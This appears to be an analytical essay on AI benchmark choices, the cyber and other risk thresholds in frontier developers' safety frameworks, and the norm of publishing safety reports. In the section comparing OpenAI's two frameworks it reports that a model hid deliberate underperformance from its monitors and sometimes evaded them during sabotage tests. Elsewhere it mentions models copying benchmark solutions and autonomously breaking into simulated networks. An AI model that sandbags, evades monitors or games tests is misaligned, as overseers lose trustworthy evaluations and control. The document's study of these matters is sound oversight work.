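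*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) also calls benchmarks "coordination devices". It simulates a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of consumers, and actors representing funders, regulators and the media. In the main set-up, new benchmarks arrive in a fixed order and an evaluator scores every developer on them. The simulated developers decide what to invest in but not what to report, so the results can't explain why real developers choose the same tests. Dave and colleagues offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses.

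### When every developer wants to come first

The game treats the developers' interests as identical, but each also prefers the format in which its own model ranks first. Suppose that Developer 1 leads on A, Developer 2 leads on B, and first place is worth an extra 2. If both report A, Developer 1 gets 4 and Developer 2 gets 2. If both report B, Developer 1 gets 3 and Developer 2 gets 5. Developer 1 will switch to B only if it thinks the chance of Developer 2 switching is above 57%, while Developer 2's threshold is only 29%. Developer 1 also prefers that both stay with A, so a public commitment to B from Developer 2 might get Developer 1 to switch but would leave it worse off than before.

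A developer that expects to come last may not want to match. If last place lowers its payoff by 4, matching on B is worth 3 − 4 = −1, and a mismatch is worth 0. It does better by reporting a test that nobody else reports, or by putting a dash in the table instead of a score.

Developers can also agree on a benchmark's name but choose settings that suit their own models. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) looks at coding scores from a week in which Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. In the published scores, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of GPT-6, and Claude Fable 5.1 was far behind. Marie doubted that ranking because companies disclose very little about the harness, prompts or tools used to produce such scores. The missing details make it hard to tell whether a company chose settings to favor its own model, though they don't prove that any did.

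### MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Language models at the time mostly continued a text and were poor at following instructions, so testers put solved questions in the prompt to show the model what to do. MMLU reserves five questions per subject for this purpose, which made five-shot the obvious setting. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, scored 43.9% with five-shot prompting, compared with 25% for random guessing.

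Five-shot then became customary. OpenAI used it when it reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which opened that year, also used it and ran thousands of models through one shared harness. By then chat models could answer a multiple-choice question without seeing examples first. In 2024 OpenAI released *simple-evals*, test software whose notes described few-shot prompts as a carryover from older kinds of model, and switched to zero-shot questions that let the model reason before answering. Developers had kept using five-shot prompts after the original purpose was gone, probably because everyone else's tables contained five-shot scores.

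Scores reported under the shared label could still differ. The two conflicting scores for LLaMA 65B, for example, were both five-shot. When Google launched Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it compared a score from a different prompting method with GPT-4's five-shot result.

By this time MMLU was close to saturation, the point at which the best models score too near the maximum for a benchmark to separate them well. Errors in the questions were a bigger problem than chance. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which is nearly half of the 13.6 points between GPT-4's score and 100%. By comparison, a score of 90% on about 14,000 questions has a standard error of only about a quarter of a point. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may only mean that a model agrees with more of the mistakes in the answer key.

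Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, compared published results in August 2026. They found no MMLU score for any of their four frontier models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The Indian company Sarvam AI did report one:

| Benchmark | Sarvam-105B | Best of the four frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.6 | Not reported |
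| MMLU-Pro | 81.7 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 11.2 | 64.7 |

A developer behind the frontier looks best on the oldest test here, but Sarvam also published the 11.2, so it was not simply choosing flattering benchmarks. It may have kept MMLU because smaller models, and the older ones its customers know, have MMLU scores to compare with. Another Indian company, Krutrim, reported only MMLU, the older coding test HumanEval and a test of Indian languages.

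Frontier developers have not completely abandoned MMLU's questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a section on GMMLU, a multilingual version, and the model also scored 91.6 on MMLU-Pro. Whether MMLU has fallen out of use depends partly on whether these variants count. Desai and colleagues found MMLU in most of the releases they checked, but those were for earlier models.

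Agarwal and Jain regard the missing MMLU scores as consistent with saturation, and the timing fits, but this is only a correlation. Developers may also have dropped MMLU because models had seen the questions in training, or because customers had become more interested in agents than in exam questions.

### SWE-bench Verified

By contrast, one developer has published its reasons for creating SWE-bench Verified and for no longer using it. The original SWE-bench (2023) takes real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem's description and the project's code, and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. Some tests check the fix, and others check that the rest of the software still works.

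OpenAI was using SWE-bench to judge whether its models could act autonomously, one of the risks in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that faulty tasks were making models look less capable than they were, which is the dangerous kind of error in a risk test. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each one, and removed the 68.3% that at least one reviewer considered seriously flawed. It then selected 500 of the remaining problems for the new benchmark. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original benchmark.

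OpenAI released the new set with the creators of the original, announced that it superseded the earlier versions, and provided a harness that made it easier to run. Each step made switching easier or gave developers a reason to expect that others would switch. By 2026, OpenAI described the set as a standard metric in frontier releases.

The shared harness standardised the grading but left developers free to choose a scaffold. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier version of SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

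Developers didn't even agree on how many SWE-bench Verified problems to run. In August 2025 OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 on the 477 problems that worked on its systems, two days after Anthropic had reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500. GPT-5 would have scored about 71.5% on the full set if it had failed all 23 missing problems, and about 76.1% if it had solved them all, so the published scores don't show which model solved more. The research organisation Epoch AI uses another subset, of 484 problems, on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It also made major changes to its scaffold in February 2026, so its scores from before and after may not be comparable.

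That same month, OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. Contamination means that models had seen the problems or solutions in training.

To look for faulty tests, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In one case the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix fails unless the model guesses the name. OpenAI checked only difficult problems, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. If those are practically unsolvable, a model without inside knowledge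 can't score much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, and progress had slowed to six points in six months.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini did so for one problem when given little more than the problem's ID number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. This is good evidence that the models had memorised some of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how much memorisation raised each model's score.

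When OpenAI introduced the benchmark in 2024, it warned that models trained on internet text were likely to have seen the tasks. Developers went on reporting scores on it for another year and a half, as we would expect from the coordination game when a format has a known weakness but no agreed replacement.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. Within eight months, frontier models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's automated review had found 200 broken tasks, and its human reviewers had found 249. Models could still score 80.3% because some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding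 test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

The coordination game assumes that everyone knows B is better, but in this case nobody could be sure. If developers think B is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 when they match, its expected value is 2, the same as A's, and the threshold for switching rises from 40% to 50%. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers and for requirements hidden in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset. This would also give developers more information about a new benchmark before they commit to it.

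### Which mechanisms fit the record?

The evidence for copying is the most direct, because Anthropic itself describes the practice. Its description shows how the company fills in its tables, but the idea that the ease of copying also influences which benchmarks it includes is only an inference.

The wish for comparable numbers fits the way Anthropic changed its coverage of SWE-bench:

| Claude model | Released | Verified | Pro |
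|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | No | Yes |

Anthropic kept reporting both for months after OpenAI had stopped, perhaps because it was unsure which one readers would use. To address contamination, Anthropic said that Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 held up when it excluded problems that showed signs of memorisation. But that comparison doesn't help a reader compare either Claude model with GPT-5.4.

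The same dates are evidence that developers don't simply imitate OpenAI. The system card for Opus 4.5 shows that Anthropic was reporting SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI recommended it, and Anthropic kept reporting Verified for at least five months after OpenAI advised dropping it. Both companies adopted Pro within a fairly short time, which could mean that one followed the other or that both responded to the same new test. Imitation may matter more for smaller companies with less confidence in their own choices. The Indian developers' results don't settle that, because those developers kept a benchmark that the companies they would presumably imitate had dropped.

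Self-interest could also explain why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 80.9%, and GPT-5.2 had 80.0%. The difference is only four or five problems out of 500, well within chance, but it meant that Anthropic, rather than OpenAI, stood to lose first place. On the other hand, OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, included its own model among the contaminated ones, and later turned against the replacement it had recommended. A company can have a good reason for dropping a test and also benefit from dropping it. The motive would be easier to judge if a developer dropped a benchmark on which its own model was clearly ahead.

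## How similar are companies' risk thresholds?

OpenAI used SWE-bench as a risk test under its safety framework. Other developers have written frameworks with similar parts and often the same names for the levels of danger. But each company decides where a level begins and what it must do when a model reaches it, so the same test result can lead to different verdicts.

### From a test result to a verdict

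A framework starts from a threat, such as someone with basic scientific training using a model to make a known biological weapon. The company works out which abilities would let a model make this much more likely, and sets them as a threshold. It then chooses tests that should reveal those abilities, and commits to certain safeguards if it concludes that a model has them.

It is hard to tell from test results whether a model has reached a risk threshold. OpenAI's High level for biological threats begins when a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools of 2021, and no benchmark measures that. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains that the company uses tests as stand-ins for the real ability and decides in advance which scores would be a warning. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached the threshold,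 but a high score doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI therefore looks at further evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model and more expensive outside tests, and makes an overall judgement. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

Two companies could therefore share every threshold and every score and still disagree, because they weigh the other evidence differently.

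Companies could also define thresholds by something other than capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the alternatives in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report on its own members' policies. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The probability and size of the harm would be the most direct measure, but nobody can estimate them reliably. Most companies have settled on capability as a compromise.

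### How the form spread

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had introduced the idea that year. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024.

Later that month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised to test their models for severe risks and reduce the risks they found. Only those three had a detailed policy at the time, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies signed later. By the time of the latest edition, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a policy. METR checked which elements each one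 contains:

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| When or how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full ability in tests | 7 |

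The elements that every policy includes are ones a company can adopt without limiting its choices much. Fewer companies have written down what would make them stop, and the policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds. METR counted whether an element is present, so it counted a firm promise and a vague one the same.

The policies overlap more on some threats than on others. Ten of the twelve name cyberattacks, and an eleventh, Cohere's, covers malware. Only six cover models that automate AI research.

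In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the Seoul signatories, listed six companies that had not published a framework, including the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Zhipu and MiniMax report many of the same benchmarks as their American rivals, but few customers compare risk thresholds when choosing a model.

METR (2025) released a framework template that anyone can copy, with example wording drawn mainly from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The template will probably make future frameworks look more alike, whether or not the companies make similar decisions.

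### The main policies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third concerns models with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, and the fourth concerns automated research.

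Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in a rewrite announced in February (Anthropic, 2026). The policy now has one column for what Anthropic plans to do by itself and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't commit to the second column unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This problem is harder than choosing a benchmark, which is a coordination game where each developer wants to switch if the others will. Here, a developer might prefer to go ahead even if it knew that everyone else would pause. Anthropic has therefore made some conditional promises. For example, if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with highly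 capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match their protections or delay its own models until it can.

The threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to write a precise definition. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to run at twice its normal rate, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. Anthropic explains this in terms of effective computing power, which combines larger computers with better algorithms. If effective computing power grows 9-fold in a normal year, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in two, so doubling the rate means 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold.

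On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both can be true, because the prospectus is about the company's research and the card is about one model. OpenAI rates individual models for self-improvement, and rated GPT-6.2 Astra High. A reader who compared that rating with Anthropic's statement in the prospectus would be comparing a judgement about one model with a forecast about a company.

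METR's latest comparison uses the September 2025 version (3.0) of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route if nobody added safeguards. The levels cover misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment.

Meta's February 2025 framework starts from catastrophic outcomes, and its test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a way of bringing one about. METR notes that xAI's August 2025 framework relies more heavily than most on numerical benchmark results. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a judgement, but the value of a numerical threshold depends on the quality of the benchmark.

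### The wording for cyberattack

The Frontier Model Forum sees an emerging consensus on two cyber thresholds. One is whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is whether it can carry out a whole attack by itself. The companies' own wording is less uniform:

| Policy | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" |
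| OpenAI, Critical and Tier 3 | Working attacks on unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Meta, first of three outcomes | "Automated end-to-end compromise" of a company network protected by best practice |
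| Amazon | "material uplift" that lets "a moderately skilled actor" find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them |
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | None |

The two ideas the Forum identifies appear in much of the table, but the companies' definitions are not interchangeable. Google DeepMind's definition mentions neither beginners nor automation. The attacker in Amazon's definition already has an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, and Meta's first outcome doesn't involve a human attacker's skill. The Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" and "material" leave a lot to each company's judgement, and that the companies don't agree on what counts as state-of-the-art security.

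Anthropic's row changed eleven days after the Forum published its report, when version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the old text. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's AI transparency law, includes tiers for cyber offence. But a reader who looks only at the company's best-known policy will find no cyber verdict to compare with OpenAI's.

### One result, three frameworks

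Suppose a tester gives a model one instruction, to take control of a simulated company network. Every computer has the latest security updates, and users need a second proof of identity to log in, but nobody is watching for intruders. The model succeeds in eight of ten runs, without human help and using only known methods of attack.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this result is very strong evidence for High, the counterpart of Tier 2, because the model automated a whole attack on a reasonably hardened target. The result isn't enough for Critical, because the methods are not new and the tester tried only one network. OpenAI could release the model once its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk.

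Google DeepMind would need to know more, because its threshold depends on expected harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on such networks, the model raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%, and each success does $5 million of damage. The additional expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $5 million = $100 million a year. With $100 million of damage per success, it would be $2 billion a year. The test provides none of these numbers, and the definition doesn't fix how much harm is "severe". If Google DeepMind decided that the model had reached the level, its policy would call for protecting the model better against theft and putting safeguards on its use.

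The result fits Meta's first outcome almost word for word, but the verdict depends on whether the model "uniquely" enables the attack. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, describes three risk levels in Meta's policy. If the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, the risk is critical and Meta stops development, though METR's excerpt from the policy limits this to risks that Meta can't mitigate. If the model helps significantly but isn't the only way to carry out the attack, the risk is high and Meta doesn't release the model. If it helps less than that, the risk is moderate and Meta can release it. So Meta might reach a milder verdict on an identical result if a competitor had already released a model with the same ability.

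The same result can therefore lead to a release with safeguards, a request for more evidence, or a halt to development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold for the result to cross.

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute later found similar ability in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Although the models had similar ability, OpenAI's main policy included levels for cyber ability and Anthropic's no longer did.

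The frameworks also use different baselines for measuring how much risk a model adds. For known biological weapons, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For new biological weapons, Anthropic compares it with the best AI models of 2023. Amazon's cyber threshold counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so it becomes harder to reach whenever someone else publishes a more capable tool. Two companies with identical models could therefore find different amounts of added risk, even if they agreed on everything else.

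### OpenAI's two schemes

OpenAI defines its own risk levels, High and Critical, in its Preparedness Framework, which was last revised in April 2025 and covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing dangers, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger.

The Frontier Governance Framework shows how OpenAI meets its obligations under California's law and the EU's code. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, from which the newer document applies the parts that regulators require. The two match only in places:

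| Area | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | High, Critical | Three tiers |
| Chemical and biological weapons | High, Critical | Three tiers, with nuclear and radiological weapons in the same category |
| AI self-improvement | High, Critical | Part of loss of control |
| Loss of control | Not a separate category | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
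| Harmful manipulation | Not a category | Named as a risk, but with no tiers yet |

For biological and chemical threats, Tier 2 has the same definition as High, and Tier 3 the same as Critical. Tier 1 covers models that add little to what people can already find. In cybersecurity, Tier 3 also has the same definition as Critical.

Loss of control has no such counterpart. A model reaches Tier 2 if it has roughly the impact of an expert doing long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from its monitors when testers pushed it to, and that it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. This is evidence that the model meets part of the Tier 2 definition, but evading monitors sometimes falls short of doing so reliably, and readers can't convert these results into a Preparedness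 rating.

The two schemes can also use "catastrophe" to mean different things. The catastrophic risks in the Frontier Governance Framework include the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Anthropic's original policy referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and its current one refers to existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under a company's legal document but not under its voluntary policy, without any contradiction.

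### How GPT-6 Astra reached Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, and had not finished testing. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

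OpenAI began applying the safeguards that Critical requires during development without waiting for a firm verdict. It isolated the model's testing environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security rules. It released the model twenty-seven days later, after its assessment had changed from "cannot rule out" to "meets".

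Evidence from outside OpenAI showed a large improvement on all but the hardest tasks. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports tests on real software and hardware. Astra had a higher success rate than Sol on easy challenges (63% vs. 14%), medium ones (30% vs. 15%) and hard ones (39% vs. 17%). Neither model solved any in the highest category, "Elite". Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so these categories are only a rough guide to difficulty. Astra's failures in the Elite category are a reason for caution about whether it meets the first half of the Critical definition, which requires attacks on many well-protected systems.

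The strongest independent evidence came three months after the release. On December 1, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, in every completed run, while Sol never succeeded. The institute sees this as a rapid advance since April, when Claude Mythos Preview completed its simulation of a weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

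Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that the model usually succeeds on this network. If the runs were independent and the true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of twelve straight successes would be under 5% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But repeated runs on one network can't show how the model would do on others, so the result bears mainly on the second half of the Critical definition, a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

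The simulation had no security team to respond to the attack, and a setup error gave the model a head start. OpenAI's definition doesn't mention a security team, so the lack of one is more a reason to doubt conclusions about real companies than to doubt the rating. The head start is a reason to doubt the rating itself, because it left the model less to do unaided. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right way to measure ability, but the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on.

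Critical is also the top level of OpenAI's scale. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are both rated Critical, and any stronger successor will be too. Under the EU's code, companies should define at least one risk tier that their model has not reached. Tier 3 for cyberattack has the same definition as Critical, so OpenAI presumably needs a fourth tier.

### Do the labels need to match?

The word "critical" alone has several meanings across the frameworks:

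| Company | What "critical" refers to | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The higher of two levels | Safeguards during development |
| Meta | The highest of three levels | Stop development if Meta can't mitigate the risk |
| Microsoft | The highest of four levels | Informs decisions on safeguards and release |
| Google DeepMind | Every threshold | Safeguards |
| Amazon | Every threshold | Safeguards |

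OpenAI released a model at the Critical risk level, while Meta's policy could require Meta to abandon a model at the level it calls Critical. Readers who know the term from one company's reports will probably misread it in another's. A shared label can be worse than different ones because nothing prompts readers to look up the definition.

But there are good reasons not to impose a single definition yet. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024 because they might miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and because its most accurate tests changed frequently. Its repeated revisions of the threshold for automated research suggest that an industry-wide definition from 2023 would soon have become outdated. If every company had adopted that definition, they would also have missed the same dangers. Companies also release models in different ways. One that lets anyone download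 its model can't later add safeguards to the copies, so it may need a lower threshold than a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

Flexibility also allows a company to move a threshold when a model comes close to it. Anthropic's July revision narrowed the threshold for automated research by excluding cases in which AI contributes a great deal but overall progress doesn't speed up. Four months later, the company declared the threshold met anyway. Readers can check this only because Anthropic publishes its old versions and lists the changes. The company also concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

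Readers could compare the models' abilities without a common definition if the same outsider tested them under the same conditions. The AI Security Institute expects to test other companies' frontier models too. If it runs them on Zero Energy with the same starting access, readers can compare a Claude model with Astra directly, even though Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold.

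## Is publishing a safety report a social norm, and who enforces it?

OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra was useful to outsiders only because the company published it, along with some of the evidence. People in the field often call publishing a safety report a norm, but it could also be a habit or advertising. The difference matters when a report becomes inconvenient. A company that publishes purely for its own reasons will stop when those reasons run out, while one that expects others to object has an extra reason to continue, at least while it thinks its rivals are still publishing.

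### What makes a practice a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines social norms by people's expectations and preferences, because behaviour alone can't distinguish a norm from a habit. For example, she brushes her teeth whether or not she expects others to, but she wouldn't ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to use seniority as the standard.

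The book's first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, gives the formal conditions. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it exists and when it applies, and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. These beliefs are sufficient for some people, but others follow the rule only if they also think somebody may punish them for breaking it.

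For system cards, each condition would leave different evidence:

| Condition | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Developers know the rule and when it applies | They argue about whether a particular release falls under it |
| They expect others to publish | Nearly all comparable releases have a report, and a missing one surprises people |
| They believe others think they should publish | They make promises and excuses instead of ignoring the question |
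| They publish because of these beliefs | A developer cuts back after its rivals do |

The last condition is the hardest to establish. Bicchieri's test is whether a developer would still want to publish if it came to believe its rivals had stopped. Anthropic has made some of its safeguards depend on what competitors do, but we can infer little from that about its reports.

Bicchieri also reserves the term for situations where people's interests partly conflict. Following the rule costs each person something, but they all gain if enough of them follow it. Suppose that a safety report costs a developer 2, in staff time, delay and embarrassing findings. Each report also gives both of two developers 1.5, because customers and governments trust the industry more. With these invented numbers, the payoffs to Developer 1 and Developer 2 are:

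| | Developer 2 publishes | Developer 2 stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 publishes | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Developer 1 stays silent | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each developer does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so neither publishes, although both would prefer that both did. Now suppose that a developer that stays silent while the other publishes meets disapproval that lowers its payoff by 1. When the other publishes, silence then yields 0.5 and publishing yields 1. When the other is silent, silence is still better, because neither can complain about the other. Disapproval turns this into a coordination game like the one over benchmarks, and Bicchieri thinks social norms do this in general. If p is the probability that the other developer will publish, the expected payoff is p − 0.5(1 − p) from publishing and 0.5p from silence, so a developer should publish only if p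 is above 50%.

The disapproval must also lower a silent developer's payoff by at least 0.5. Otherwise, silence would still be the better choice whatever the other developer did. A sense of obligation or a lower reporting cost could make up the difference. If the report costs less than 1.5, a developer gains by publishing even if nobody else does, and no norm is needed to explain why it publishes.

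### What companies promised in 2023

When companies don't publish safety reports, critics often cite the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the original seven signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI was not among them.

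The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits the companies to publish a report for every significant new public release within its scope. The report should cover the safety evaluations they ran, limitations that affect how people should use the model, effects on society such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible.

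The commitments set no deadline or minimum length, so a thin report published a month after launch would arguably satisfy them. They also have no means of enforcement, and PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* points out that they leave open who would hold the companies accountable.

The scope is ambiguous too. It covers only models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the examples given. If the frontier is fixed at its July 2023 level, nearly every major model of 2025 is above it. If it moves with the industry, a company has to publish a report only when it releases the most powerful model yet, so a developer that always trails by a few months never has to publish one.

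### Late and missing reports

Developers tested these expectations several times in 2025, and xAI did so again in 2026:

| Release | Released | Safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Deep Research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About three weeks |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | No system card | – |
| xAI, Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |
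| xAI, Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | July 14, 2026 | 6 days |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | Dated August 12, 2026 | Unclear |

The dates for the Grok reports are the ones printed on them, so xAI may have posted them somewhat later.

OpenAI's Deep Research searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI first offered it only to subscribers paying $200 a month, and published its system card on the day it opened the tool to cheaper plans. According to the card, OpenAI had tested the tool before the first launch. The delay drew the most attention later, when Google did something similar and critics began to see a pattern.

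Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model and claimed that it led common benchmarks by a wide margin. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published one, and Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described this as an apparent breach of Google's promises. They thought the White House commitments almost certainly covered the model. If Google's claims about the model were right, the commitments covered it under both readings of the text.

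Two of the critics they quoted were outside the industry. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, found the failures particularly disappointing because the companies had volunteered to produce the reports. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute compared the practice to putting a car or plane on the market and investigating its safety later.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, offered a more specific defence, saying that Google regarded the release as experimental and would publish a card when it made the model generally available. The card Google published in mid-April was six pages long. A later version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, covers an updated model from May. In a footnote, Google renames the model it had previously called "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)".

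OpenAI said it did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because the model wasn't a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that system cards are the industry's main way of telling the public what safety testing it has done. In May, OpenAI launched a web page of safety test results that included GPT-4.1, but it did not publish a full card.

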